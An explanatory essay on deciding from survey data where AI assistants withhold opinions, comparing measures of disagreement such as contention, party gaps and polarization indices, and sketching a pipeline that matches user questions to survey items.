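# Using Opinion Data from Different Groups to Decide Where AI Models Should Withhold Opinions

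## What does it mean for an assistant to withhold an opinion, and who decides when it should?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous body of writing. Their makers then train them further to behave in particular ways, including how they handle opinions. If a user asks whether the Earth orbits the Sun, the assistant answers. If the user asks whether abortion should be legal, the assistant will often describe the arguments without saying which side it favours. The companies that build the assistants mostly decide which questions to treat in which way. An alternative is to use opinion surveys to find out how far people disagree about a question, and have the assistant withhold its own view where they disagree a lot.

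The choice matters because assistants can change people's opinions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case though nobody intended to persuade them. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, and AI companies reacted by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. According to Stray and colleagues, it is still unclear what neutrality should mean for an AI model.

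### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether their country should tax carbon emissions. The assistant might refuse, saying that it does not discuss political questions. It might give only facts, such as that a carbon tax puts a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide and makes fossil fuels more expensive, and that Sweden has had one since 1991. It might give a balanced answer that sets out the main arguments for and against the tax without favouring either side. Or it might state an opinion, for example that the country should, on the whole, have a carbon tax.

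An assistant withholds an opinion when it doesn't say which answer it favours. Facts-only and balanced answers both do this while still informing the user, whereas a refusal withholds the information too. Stray and colleagues draw on this difference to criticise tests that measure only political slant, since a refusal can be free of slant and still please nobody. In their study, they had a model write balanced answers in a fixed format, with one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence acknowledging tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. People on opposite sides of American political issues approved of these answers at nearly equal rates.

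A contested question is one on which the assistant is meant to withhold its opinion. The label describes how the assistant should treat the question, not whether the evidence and arguments leave room for both answers.

Withholding opinions is only one of several ways to make an AI system less partisan. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor universally desirable, and they propose eight techniques for approximating it. A policy brief on their work, Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), groups these techniques by whether they apply to a system's output, the system itself or the ecosystem of AI systems. All four answers about the carbon tax are output-level choices. At the ecosystem level, there could be a market of assistants that openly hold different views, none of them neutral. Stray and colleagues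 accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, but they would still rather have some sources that everyone trusts than rival sources each trusted by its own camp.

The case against perfect neutrality also applies to withholding opinions. What looks neutral to one person can look biased to another, and the middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An assistant that lays out two sides of the carbon tax question has already decided that there are two sides worth presenting, which arguments represent them, and that this question deserves such treatment when another does not.

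An assistant can also slant an answer without stating an opinion. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. Their simplest example is two sentences that give the same facts about a politician's speech but leave different impressions. In one, the speech went down well but contained controversial claims; in the other, it contained controversial claims but went down well. In a longer example, they asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to criticise Christianity and then Islam. For Christianity, the model produced a long list of harms. For Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack on any religion and instead offered criticism of specific doctrines, laws and movements. A rule about withholding opinions would allow both replies because neither takes an overt political position, so the rule needs a separate check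 on framing alongside it.

### Who draws the line now

OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's release notes, lists no further revision up to November 24.

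Under this version, the model approaches questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models) can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, distinguishes two kinds of default. Context alone can override a guideline, such as a rule about tone. For example, in the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Objectivity is a higher-level default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's stated reason is that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes",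 and an explicit request keeps any change of stance visible.

A user who writes "argue for a carbon tax" gets an argument for it, but a user whose earlier conversations suggest an environmentalist gets the same objective treatment of the tax as anyone else. The harder case is a user who asks, "What do you think?" Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked. Newsroom America's fuller wording, in which the user asks for a particular perspective, suggests that the model does this only when the user picks the side. The model can argue for that side while withholding its own opinion, just as a debating coach can write either team's speech.

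In ChatGPT and its other products, OpenAI has also committed never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a conversation. This is one of its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz (2026) found unchanged in the October revision. Comparing the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz judged them "philosophically and practically similar" overall, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

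An instruction to be objective by default is least sufficient in difficult cases. An objective reply to "is the planet warming?" is yes, while an objective reply to "should there be a carbon tax?" presumably describes the considerations. For an assistant to treat these questions differently, someone must already have sorted questions into those with an answer to report and those with competing views to describe. Many questions involve both, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment or whether nuclear power is safe.

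At OpenAI, the staff ultimately decide when a model should withhold an opinion. Anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The public also has some say. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company made several improvements after gathering public input through a process it calls collective alignment. With the October 2026 version, it again asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. However, this process consults people on the wording of general rules and does not measure opinion question by question, and the company decides what to do with the replies. The company can also change the rules often, and it announced five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants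 its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow it.

The companies also decide what counts as political when they choose topics for their tests of political bias. Stray and colleagues reviewed the tests that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have described. They call the tests proprietary and the methods opaque, and object that all three consider only slant between American liberals and conservatives, leave out ratings by human participants, and never rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "neutral". If they are right that the tests consider only this divide, a question that splits people by religion, region or generation might go untested, even if people argue about it bitterly.

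### Leaving the judgment to a model

OpenAI argues against relying on a model, however capable, to work out for itself where to hold back. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively, but in the company's view it does not settle which tradeoffs to make between values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make every decision about where to hold back.

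Phan and colleagues nevertheless leave much of the judgment to one. They start from a different position than OpenAI, arguing that a strong stance is not in itself a bias. In their example, a person who hates cats is not biased against cats if that person dislikes all animals equally. They want a model to be consistent, so they pair subjects with matching roles on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, ask the model to argue for and against each, and compare the results.

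They then train a model to be more consistent. For each topic in one half of the training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. Gemini also acts as judge, placing each new answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning example) to 5 (like the right-leaning one). The reward is a product:

reward = (score for balance) × (score for helpfulness)

The balance score is highest at 3, the midpoint. The helpfulness score is zero for broken output, small for noncommittal answers and large for substantive ones. The two scores are multiplied, so a noncommittal answer exactly at the midpoint gets a low combined score. After training on roughly 500 prompts scored this way and 500 scored on helpfulness alone, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on even framing and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness.

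The method gets results, but it depends heavily on how Gemini portrays left and right, since Gemini's two examples determine the midpoint. Phan and colleagues note that models differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, so they used a different model, GPT-5.5, to score the final results. The ranking of models held up when they changed the judge. The method is also limited to left-right disputes because it needs a left-leaning and a right-leaning example.

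Researchers disagree about whether withholding an opinion is good at all. Phan and colleagues list "presenting both sides without resolution" and declining to commit to a stance among the habits that make an answer unhelpful. Stray and colleagues designed their balanced answers to do exactly that. Some of the conflict comes from the prompts. Phan and colleagues' test asks the model to argue a side, so a two-sided reply ignores the request. Stray and colleagues worked from questions posted on Reddit, many of which were loaded but few of which were requests for propaganda. Even so, the two groups would train an assistant to answer a plain question about the carbon tax differently.

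### Different models, different lines

Because each company makes its own judgments, different assistants can give different kinds of answers to the same question. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness scores measure this indirectly, since hedging, refusing and declining to commit all lower the score. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 87.6%, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 82.9%, GPT-5.5 76.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.8%. Another xAI model, Grok 4.3, scored 71.5%, about 16 points below Grok 4.1 Fast, so the gap within one company was as large as the gap between companies. These figures mix several kinds of unhelpfulness and come from prompts that ask for a side, so they do not directly show how often each model volunteers or withholds its own view. They also describe the models of spring 2026, and OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October.

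According to Stanford HAI's summary, Fisher and colleagues tested ten models and found that open-source models showed more political bias overall and engaged more readily with harmful content. Stray and colleagues collected the answers that models give with minimal prompting. One participant in their study liked a Grok reply on gun control because it stated its answer at once. Another thought a Claude reply on birthright citizenship was biased because it described the opposing view as "deeply difficult to defend". These two comments are weak evidence of how the models usually behave, but they show that leading assistants sometimes take sides, or come close to it, on questions that divide Americans, and that users notice.

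None of this variation is necessarily wrong, since companies may reasonably want different products. But a user who gets a plain answer from one assistant and a two-sided one from another cannot tell whether the difference comes from the question, a considered policy or an accident of training.

### The proposal

The alternative is to replace these judgments with a measurement, in three steps:

1. Measure how much people disagree about a question, using their answers to surveys.
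2. Set a threshold, the level of disagreement at which the question counts as contested.
3. Have the assistant withhold its opinion on every question above the threshold.

Suppose a survey finds 52% of a country in favour of a carbon tax and 48% against. That is nearly an even split, so disagreement would exceed any sensible threshold for withholding an opinion, and the assistant would give the facts or a balanced answer. If 97% of people gave the same answer to another question, disagreement would fall below the threshold, and the assistant could say what it thinks. People would still have to decide whom to survey, how to phrase the question and where to set the threshold, but they would make those decisions once, in general terms and potentially in public, instead of ruling on each topic as it came up.

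The closest thing to this in the research literature is a suggestion at the end of Stray and colleagues' paper. They chose their 20 issues partly by hand, guided by an earlier study's list of topics and by national surveys on which problems Americans consider most important. For each issue, they then searched past surveys for a commonly asked question that captured the main disagreement. To extend the method to other countries, they propose identifying controversial issues from data on public opinion or legislators' votes. They also suggest that clustering, which groups people by the similarity of their views, could identify a small set of positions that represents the population, so that researchers need not assume the sides of an issue in advance.

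Stray and colleagues propose this as a way to extend an evaluation, not as a rule for assistants in use, where a mistake would matter more. Researchers can drop a poorly chosen issue from a benchmark, but if the data put a question on an assistant's list of contested questions, everyone who asks it gets an answer without a conclusion. Surveys can find people divided on questions of fact as well as questions of value. Before looking at any division of opinion, Stray and colleagues excluded questions of fact by hand, such as whether the climate is changing, and kept only questions of value, such as whether people favour carbon taxes.

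## How can disagreement between groups be measured?

Building a list of contested questions from survey data requires a measure of disagreement, and social scientists have proposed many. Some measure pooled disagreement, meaning how divided a whole population is, regardless of group. Others compare groups, such as the supporters of two parties. A population can be evenly divided on a question while its groups do not differ at all, so the choice of measure affects which questions end up on the list.

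Suppose that a country has two parties of equal size, and a survey puts four yes-or-no questions to their supporters.

| Question | Party 1, yes | Party 2, yes | Everyone, yes | Contention | Gap | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 | 80 points | 64% |
| C | 95% | 65% | 80% | 0.64 | 30 points | 14% |
| D | 55% | 45% | 50% | 1 | 10 points | 1% |

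Each party is evenly split on A, and the two parties give nearly opposite answers to B. Most supporters of both parties answer yes to C, though Party 2's majority is much smaller. The parties lean slightly in opposite directions on D. The last three columns give three measures of disagreement.

### Contention

Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, start from the chance that two people picked at random hold conflicting views. If a share p of the population answers yes and everyone else answers no, the chance of picking a yes and then a no is p(1 − p). The opposite order is equally likely, so the chance of a conflict is 2p(1 − p). This is never more than one half, which it reaches when the population splits evenly. The researchers therefore rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

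contention = 4p(1 − p)

On question C, 80% of the whole population answers yes, so contention is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. On A, B and D, the population splits evenly, so contention is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the maximum.

A and B therefore get the same score, even though party strongly predicts people's answers to B and doesn't predict their answers to A. Any measure calculated from the pooled share p alone, as this one is, has the same limitation.

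Contention also stays high when one side has a clear majority. The formula is equivalent to one minus the square of the majority's lead, so a 70–30 split, with a lead of 0.4, has a contention of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The 52–48 split in the earlier carbon tax example has a contention of almost 1, a 90–10 split has 0.36 and a 97–3 split has 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, an assistant would withhold its opinion until about 85% of people agreed.

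Some real questions have low contention scores, but few on political websites do. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated contention for 52 questions on iSideWith, a website that matches Americans with political candidates. The lowest score was 0.26, for whether the federal government should continue to preserve national parks. A score of 0.26 means that about 93% of people are on one side. Background checks for gun buyers came next at 0.39. Several questions scored above 0.99, including whether to declare war on ISIS.

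For a question with k possible answers, where pᵢ is the share of people who give answer i, the general formula adds up the chances of every conflicting pair:

contention = k/(k − 1) × Σ 2pᵢpⱼ, summed over all pairs of different answers

In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) sets out both this version and the two-answer version, and uses contention to audit a language model. The factor k/(k − 1) keeps the maximum at 1 however many answers there are, but it also means that adding a rarely chosen answer can sharply lower contention. If an evenly divided yes-or-no question gains a third answer that one person in a hundred chooses, contention falls from 1 to about 0.76, though hardly anyone has changed their answer. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues warn that the factor may complicate comparisons between questions with different numbers of answers. A rule that applied one threshold to all questions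 would need to allow for this.

The way people with no view are counted can also change the result substantially. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues keep them in the population but treat them as conflicting with nobody. Among people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election, contention between Trump and Clinton was 0.89. Including the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote lowered it to 0.31. Both people in a pair must hold a view to conflict, so if only 70% of people have a view, contention falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it would otherwise be. An evenly divided question could therefore fall below a threshold of 0.5 because 30% of people answered "don't know". That would be a questionable reason for an assistant to start giving its opinion, since undecided people may be the easiest to sway.

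### Answers on a scale

Many survey items ask how strongly people agree or disagree. Contention, in its usual form, treats "strongly favour" and "favour" as just as much in conflict as "strongly favour" and "strongly oppose". Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes little sense for answers along a spectrum and suggest allowing for degrees of conflict.

An older measure, the agreement index from Van der Eijk's *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales* (2001), takes the order of the answers into account. It runs from −1, when half the people are at each end of the scale, to 1, when everyone gives the same answer. An even spread across all the answers scores 0.

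Suppose 30% of people strongly favour a carbon tax, 10% favour it, 10% are neutral, 10% oppose it and 40% strongly oppose it. Van der Eijk's method calculates the index by cutting a bar chart of these percentages into horizontal layers, from the bottom up. Within a layer, every answer that appears has the same percentage.

| Layer | Strongly favour | Favour | Neutral | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Weight | Agreement |
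|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each layer's weight is its share of all respondents. The index is the weighted average of the layers' agreement scores, which here is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.30.

The agreement scores themselves come from a formula that *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) gives in full:

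agreement of a layer = U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

Here K is the number of answers on the scale and S is the number that appear in the layer. The part in brackets is 1 if the layer contains a single answer and 0 if it contains all of them. U shows whether the answers in the layer sit next to each other:

U = ((K − 2) × TU − (K − 1) × TDU) / ((K − 2) × (TU + TDU))

TU and TDU are counts of sets of three answers on the scale in which two appear in the layer and one does not. TDU is the number of sets in which the missing answer lies between the other two, and TU is the number in which it lies to one side. When the answers in a layer have no gaps between them, TDU is 0 and U is 1. In layer 2, only the two end answers appear and all three missing answers lie between them, so TU is 0, TDU is 3, and U is (3 × 0 − 4 × 3) / (3 × 3) = −4/3. Multiplying this by the part in brackets, which is 3/4, gives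 −1. Layers with only one answer, or with all of them, contain no sets of either kind, and U is set to 1.

Now suppose the same numbers of people are on each side, but most of them hold milder views: 10% strongly favour the tax, 30% favour it, 10% are neutral, 40% oppose it and 10% strongly oppose it. The index rises from −0.30 to +0.17. Contention doesn't change. If neutral people count as having no view, it is 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 in both cases.

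The index requires at least three possible answers, according to the documentation for agrmt, a software package that calculates it, so it cannot score questions A to D. It also combines all respondents' answers regardless of their group. In the first carbon tax example, the index would be −0.30 whether the tax's supporters all belonged to one party and its opponents to the other, or both were spread evenly across the two parties.

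### Differences between groups

The simplest way to bring groups in is to subtract one group's share from the other's:

gap = |p₁ − p₂|

The gap is 90 − 10 = 80 points on B and 0 on A, so, unlike contention, it distinguishes the two questions. But a rule based only on the gap would treat A as settled, even though half of the population disagrees with the other half.

The gap also doesn't show whether the groups are on opposite sides, so anyone using it needs to look at the two shares too. C has a gap of 30 points, yet a majority of each party answers yes. If the shares were 65% and 35%, the gap would be the same but the parties would have opposite majorities.

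Measuring disagreement also requires choosing the groups. Comparing Democrats with Republicans seems natural in the United States, but most democracies have more than two sizeable parties, and some countries have only one party or none. For this reason, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, object to using party gaps as an international measure and find their groups by clustering instead.

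A more elaborate measure gives the share of all disagreement that lies between groups. Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, use a statistic from population genetics called F_ST, which can be written in terms of contention:

between-group share = 1 − (average contention within groups) / (contention in the whole population)

The average gives larger groups more weight. For yes-or-no questions, the result equals the share of total variance that lies between groups. On B, contention within each party is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, compared with 1 for the whole population, so the between-group share is 64%. On C, contention is 0.19 in Party 1 and 0.91 in Party 2, which averages 0.55. Dividing this by the whole population's 0.64 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a between-group share of about 14%. Party 2 is quite divided on C, even though the country as a whole leans heavily towards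 yes.

Desmet and Wacziarg applied this statistic to 76 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, for 1972 to 2016. They divided people in eleven ways, including by party, religion, race, income and education. On average, between-group shares were only about 1–3%. All eleven characteristics together explained only 15.1% of the variation in people's answers in 2016, so most disagreement among Americans is between people who belong to the same groups.

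These percentages make the differences look smaller than they would as gaps. For two groups of equal size, the between-group share is the square of the gap divided by contention. If the population is evenly divided on a question, a share of 1% corresponds to a gap of 10 points, as on D, and 3% to about 17 points. Few people would call a 17-point difference between two parties extremely small. The percentages are also averages over many questions and many ways of dividing people, so some gaps are much larger.

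### Esteban and Ray's measure

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a measure in 1994 that tries to capture how much hostility a pattern of opinion could produce. They assume that people feel more alienated from others the further apart their positions are, and that this matters more when people have many others on their own side. Their measure adds up these feelings across the population:

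P = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here πᵢ is the share of people in group i, yᵢ is the group's position, and |yᵢ − yⱼ| is the distance between groups i and j. The researcher chooses α, which must be above 0 and can go up to about 1.6. A higher α gives more weight to large groups. If α were 0, the formula would measure only how far apart people are on average, regardless of whether they form large groups.

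For yes-or-no questions, the measure adds little. If the two groups are the people who answer yes and the people who answer no, and α is 1, P equals p(1 − p), which is exactly a quarter of contention. A, B and D tie again. If the groups are instead the two parties, each positioned by its share of yes answers, P is proportional to the gap between those shares.

On a scale, though, Esteban and Ray's measure can rank distributions differently from the agreement index. With α set to 1 and neighbouring answers one unit apart, P is 1 when half of the population is at each end of a five-point scale. The strongly divided carbon tax example scores 0.54, the milder version scores 0.34 and an even spread scores 0.32. The milder version ranks as slightly more polarized than an even spread because it contains two sizeable camps. The agreement index ranks the milder version as less polarized than an even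 spread because fewer people are at the ends.

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, find that Esteban and Ray's original theory can produce counter-intuitive rankings. They trace the problem to an unnecessary assumption that individuals can be divided into ever smaller pieces. Dropping it allows a wider family of measures that still satisfy the theory's axioms, but anyone writing a rule then has even more measures to choose from.

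These conflicts also arise in real data. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers political attitudes in 155 countries, compares how widely opinions are spread, how strongly they cluster around two peaks and how closely they line up with other opinions. On the paper's main example, countries with more widely spread opinions tended to have a weaker two-peaked pattern (correlation −0.31), but on economic left–right attitudes they tended to have a stronger one (+0.44). The paper treats its country rankings with caution and concludes that polarization is several separate things. The phrase "polarized questions" would therefore be too vague to use in a rule.

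### Polarization and sorting

Political scientists distinguish polarization, in which people's opinions move apart, from sorting, in which opinions stay the same but line up more closely with party. Question D can turn into question B through sorting alone. Suppose two parties have 100 supporters each, and 55 in Party 1 and 45 in Party 2 answer yes. Then 35 people who answer no leave Party 1 for Party 2, and 35 who answer yes move the other way. Party 1 now has 90 supporters who answer yes, and Party 2 has 10. The gap has grown from 10 points to 80, although nobody has changed their mind and contention is still 1.

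Opinion polarizes between the first carbon tax example and the second. People on each side move from mild views to strong ones, and the agreement index falls from +0.17 to −0.30. This could happen without anyone changing party.

The argument over which of these has happened in the United States goes back to a 1996 study by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio and colleagues. In *What polarizes citizens?*, Teney, Pietrantuono and Wolfram (2024) describe that study as a landmark. They apply the agreement index to 817 survey items in Germany and use "polarization" to mean answers that gather at opposite ends of a scale.

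Fiorina (2024) argues in *Once More Unto the Breach* that Americans have mostly sorted into parties by ideology. The proportions who call themselves liberal, moderate and conservative have changed little in about fifty years, and moderates are still the largest group. The Democratic Party had as many conservatives as liberals in 1980, but liberals now outnumber conservatives in the party by five to one. The share of Republicans who call themselves conservative has risen from around half to nearly three quarters.

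The measures can give very different results for an issue such as abortion. Fiorina cites surveys in which 60% of Americans in 2020 and 63% in 2024 thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. That gives a contention of 0.91 in both years, even though the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in between. The average Democrat and the average Republican did not differ much on the issue until the early 1990s, but the parties have since moved far apart. A rule that used only party gaps might have let an assistant give its opinion on abortion in 1985 but not in 2024, although the public was divided throughout.

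Fiorina's examples from the 1960s are an even stronger argument against relying on party gaps. The Democratic Party then included both the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of further civil rights, with Republicans in between. It also included both Vietnam War protesters and construction workers who beat them up. These disputes led to more violence than today's, but they were largely between members of the same party.

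Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, reached a similar conclusion using surveys from 1972 to 2004. They found that issue partisanship, the correlation between people's views on an issue and their party, rose substantially. But they found little evidence of a rise in issue alignment, the correlation between people's views on different issues.

Newer research suggests that this has changed. In the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, Martin Wattenberg and Austin Kozlowski discuss evidence that Americans' views have become more consistent across issues. Young and colleagues group people by their opinions and find that polarization in the United States increased between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the groups moved further apart between 2008 and 2020. Sorting into parties cannot explain this increase, because the groups are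 not based on party membership.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Fiorina accepts that opinions have become more consistent but does not count this as polarization, since people's views on individual issues are no more extreme. Young and colleagues do count it, because a society in which the same two camps disagree about everything is more divided than one in which people have different opponents on different issues. They also object to Fiorina's earlier practice of treating a lack of middling answers as a sign of polarization. If everyone held the same strong opinion, nobody would give a middling answer, but there would be no division.

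Much of this argument matters little for a rule that classifies one question at a time. Whether views on a carbon tax correlate with views on gun control is important for understanding a society, but it doesn't change how many people disagree about the tax. Sorting is harder to ignore because, after D has turned into B, an assistant that answers yes still contradicts half the population but now also appears to side with Party 1.

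### Whether people care

People can also be sharply divided over something unimportant. In February 2015, a photograph of a dress spread around the world because some people saw the dress as black and blue and others as white and gold. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated a contention of 0.88 from a BuzzFeed poll about the dress with 3.5 million responses. That is almost the same as the 0.89 for the votes cast in the 2016 presidential election.

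They therefore suggest that controversy has at least two dimensions, contention and importance. They also considered adding conviction, or how strongly people hold their views, but thought it would not be enough to separate the dress from a serious dispute, because people can be very sure of what colour they see.

iSideWith asks its users to rate the importance of each issue, which allowed the researchers to plot the two dimensions against each other. Gun control, abortion and the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, scored high on both. Whether the government should offer incentives for trucks to run on alternative fuels was highly contentious, but users rated it as unimportant. Preserving national parks was somewhat important but not contentious.

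The researchers describe this model as a hypothesis and do not give a formula for combining the two dimensions. Multiplying them would be risky for an assistant because a low importance rating could cancel out deep disagreement, and an average rating can hide a small group who care intensely. For example, truck fuel may matter little to most Americans but a great deal to truck drivers. It would be safer to use importance to exclude questions that hardly anyone in any group cares about.

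Survey items are already selected for importance to some extent. Rystrøm leaves importance out of the audit on the assumption that any topic on iSideWith matters to some degree. Leaving it out works less well for an assistant, which also gets questions about trivial topics such as dresses.

### Which measures suit the purpose

An assistant has two reasons to withhold an opinion on a divided question: many of the people it talks to would disagree, and giving the opinion might put the assistant on one group's side. Pooled disagreement is the better guide to how many people would disagree, and the gap between groups is the better guide to whether the assistant would be taking sides.

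Contention is the best starting point because it counts disagreement wherever it occurs. It identifies A and D as well as B, and would also have identified a dispute within a single party if enough people were on each side. It is also easy to explain to the public, especially if the threshold is expressed as a majority, such as 85–15, instead of a score.

For answers on a scale, it makes sense to calculate contention from the combined total on each side. The agreement index shows how strongly people disagree, but it would be a poor way to decide when to withhold an opinion. In the milder carbon tax example, its value of +0.17 suggests some agreement, yet 40% of people favour the tax and 50% oppose it. An assistant that took either side would contradict a large part of the population, even though the disagreement is mild.

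Contention alone can miss a small group's disagreement. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of a country, and all its members answer no to a question to which everyone else answers yes. Contention is only 0.19, well below most plausible thresholds, but the gap between the groups is 100 percentage points. The gap is therefore a useful second test, along with checking whether the groups have opposite majorities.

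The between-group share is less suitable for this second test because it measures the difference between groups relative to total disagreement. If 100% of one party and 90% of the other answer yes, the between-group share is about 5%. That is higher than the 1% for D, although 95% of the population agrees on the answer. The share is more useful for explaining a division that contention has already revealed, since it shows how much of the disagreement is between groups. Esteban and Ray's measure reduces to contention or the gap on simple questions. For questions answered on a scale, someone has to choose a value of α, and that choice would be hard to justify to the public.

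If we use both contention and the gap, A, B and D are contested at any reasonable threshold, since the population splits evenly on all three. C is harder to classify. Four out of five people answer yes, including a majority of each party, but the parties are 30 points apart and more than a third of Party 2 disagrees. Whether an assistant should give its opinion on C depends on where the thresholds are set.

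## How would survey data be turned into a rule a model can follow?

A program can easily measure disagreement and apply a threshold once the developer has collected survey items and the program has matched the user's question to one of them. Matching is harder, and most questions users ask have never appeared in a survey.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user writes, "My father is dying of cancer and wants his doctor to end his life. Would the doctor be doing something wrong?"

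The developer has to build a bank of survey items long before this conversation. Public surveys offer plenty. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues gathered 3,362 multiple-choice questions from two American sources, the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and the General Social Survey, along with different groups' answers. Each entry in the bank needs the item's exact wording and answer options, the country and date, and the share of each opinion group that gave each answer. The developer also has to remove items that ask people for something other than an opinion, such as how often they go to church, and set aside questions of fact, as Stray and colleagues did by hand.

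Suppose the bank contains the questions "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "Do you believe that euthanasia should be legalized?" *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) uses both as examples of questions on one topic.

To find a match, a program can convert the survey items and the user's message into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The program picks out the few items closest to the user's message, and a language model then checks each one. An item should pass only if a person's answer to it would also tell us how that person would answer the user. The user asks whether the doctor would be doing wrong, so the moral item passes and the legal item fails. The moral item still passes even though "yes" to it means "no" to the user, because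 swapping the answers doesn't change how contentious the question is.

Suppose 60% of people answered yes to the moral item, including 75% of Party 1 and 45% of Party 2. Contention is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, and the gap between the parties is 30 points. With a contention threshold of 0.5, the item is contested.

The developer can apply this in two ways. The program can look up each question during the conversation and, if it is contested, add an instruction to withhold an opinion. Or the developer can run thousands of sample questions through the earlier steps, then train the model to withhold its opinion on the contested ones and answer the others plainly.

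A trained model needs no lookup and may handle unusual phrasing better, but nobody can trace a particular reply back to a survey item, and the developer has to retrain the model to use new survey results. A lookup records which item and figures led to the reply, and the developer can correct one entry without changing the others. If the rule is meant to be one that outsiders can check, the lookup seems the better choice.

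Either way, this user should get a balanced answer. It might explain what the law allows where the father lives and how palliative care can help him. It might then explain why some people think it is acceptable for a doctor to end a life at the patient's request and why others think it is always wrong.

### When the match is wrong

Suppose the program had picked the legal item instead, and 88% of people had answered yes to it. Contention would be 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the assistant would tell someone with a dying father whether it thinks the doctor would be doing wrong, even though people split 60–40 on that question. This could happen even with accurate survey data. As Moore and colleagues point out, a person can oppose euthanasia morally without opposing it legally, so agreement about the law doesn't show agreement about the morality.

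Mistakes in the other direction are less serious but probably more common. "Is euthanasia legal in Belgium?" shares most of its words with the legal item, but it is a question of fact, and the answer has been yes since 2002. If the question were carelessly matched to that item, the assistant would treat it as a matter of opinion.

Some mismatches are hard for people to spot. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase survey-style questions, then read the English paraphrases. They removed three of the 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had subtly changed. One pair asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and whether it is the government's responsibility to offer one. Someone could favour the policy without thinking the government has a duty to provide it. That rate is low, but GPT-4's task was to preserve the meaning. Users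 aren't paraphrasing survey items, so their questions often won't match any one item.

A loose match also loses a lot of information. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rates any source of predicted survey results by how many randomly chosen people's answers would be equally accurate on average. On weekly American polls, an earlier round of the same question, typically 12 days old, was worth 286 people. On a broader set of older surveys, the same question asked in another country was worth 10, and the average result of other questions with the same answer options was worth 8. Guessing that every answer is equally popular was worth 4.

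The matching program should therefore be able to return no item when none is suitable. If it always has to return one, it will return many bad matches, each with a precise-looking figure.

### Where to set the threshold

With any threshold, the assistant will sometimes give an opinion on a divisive question and sometimes withhold one needlessly. Lowering the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common.

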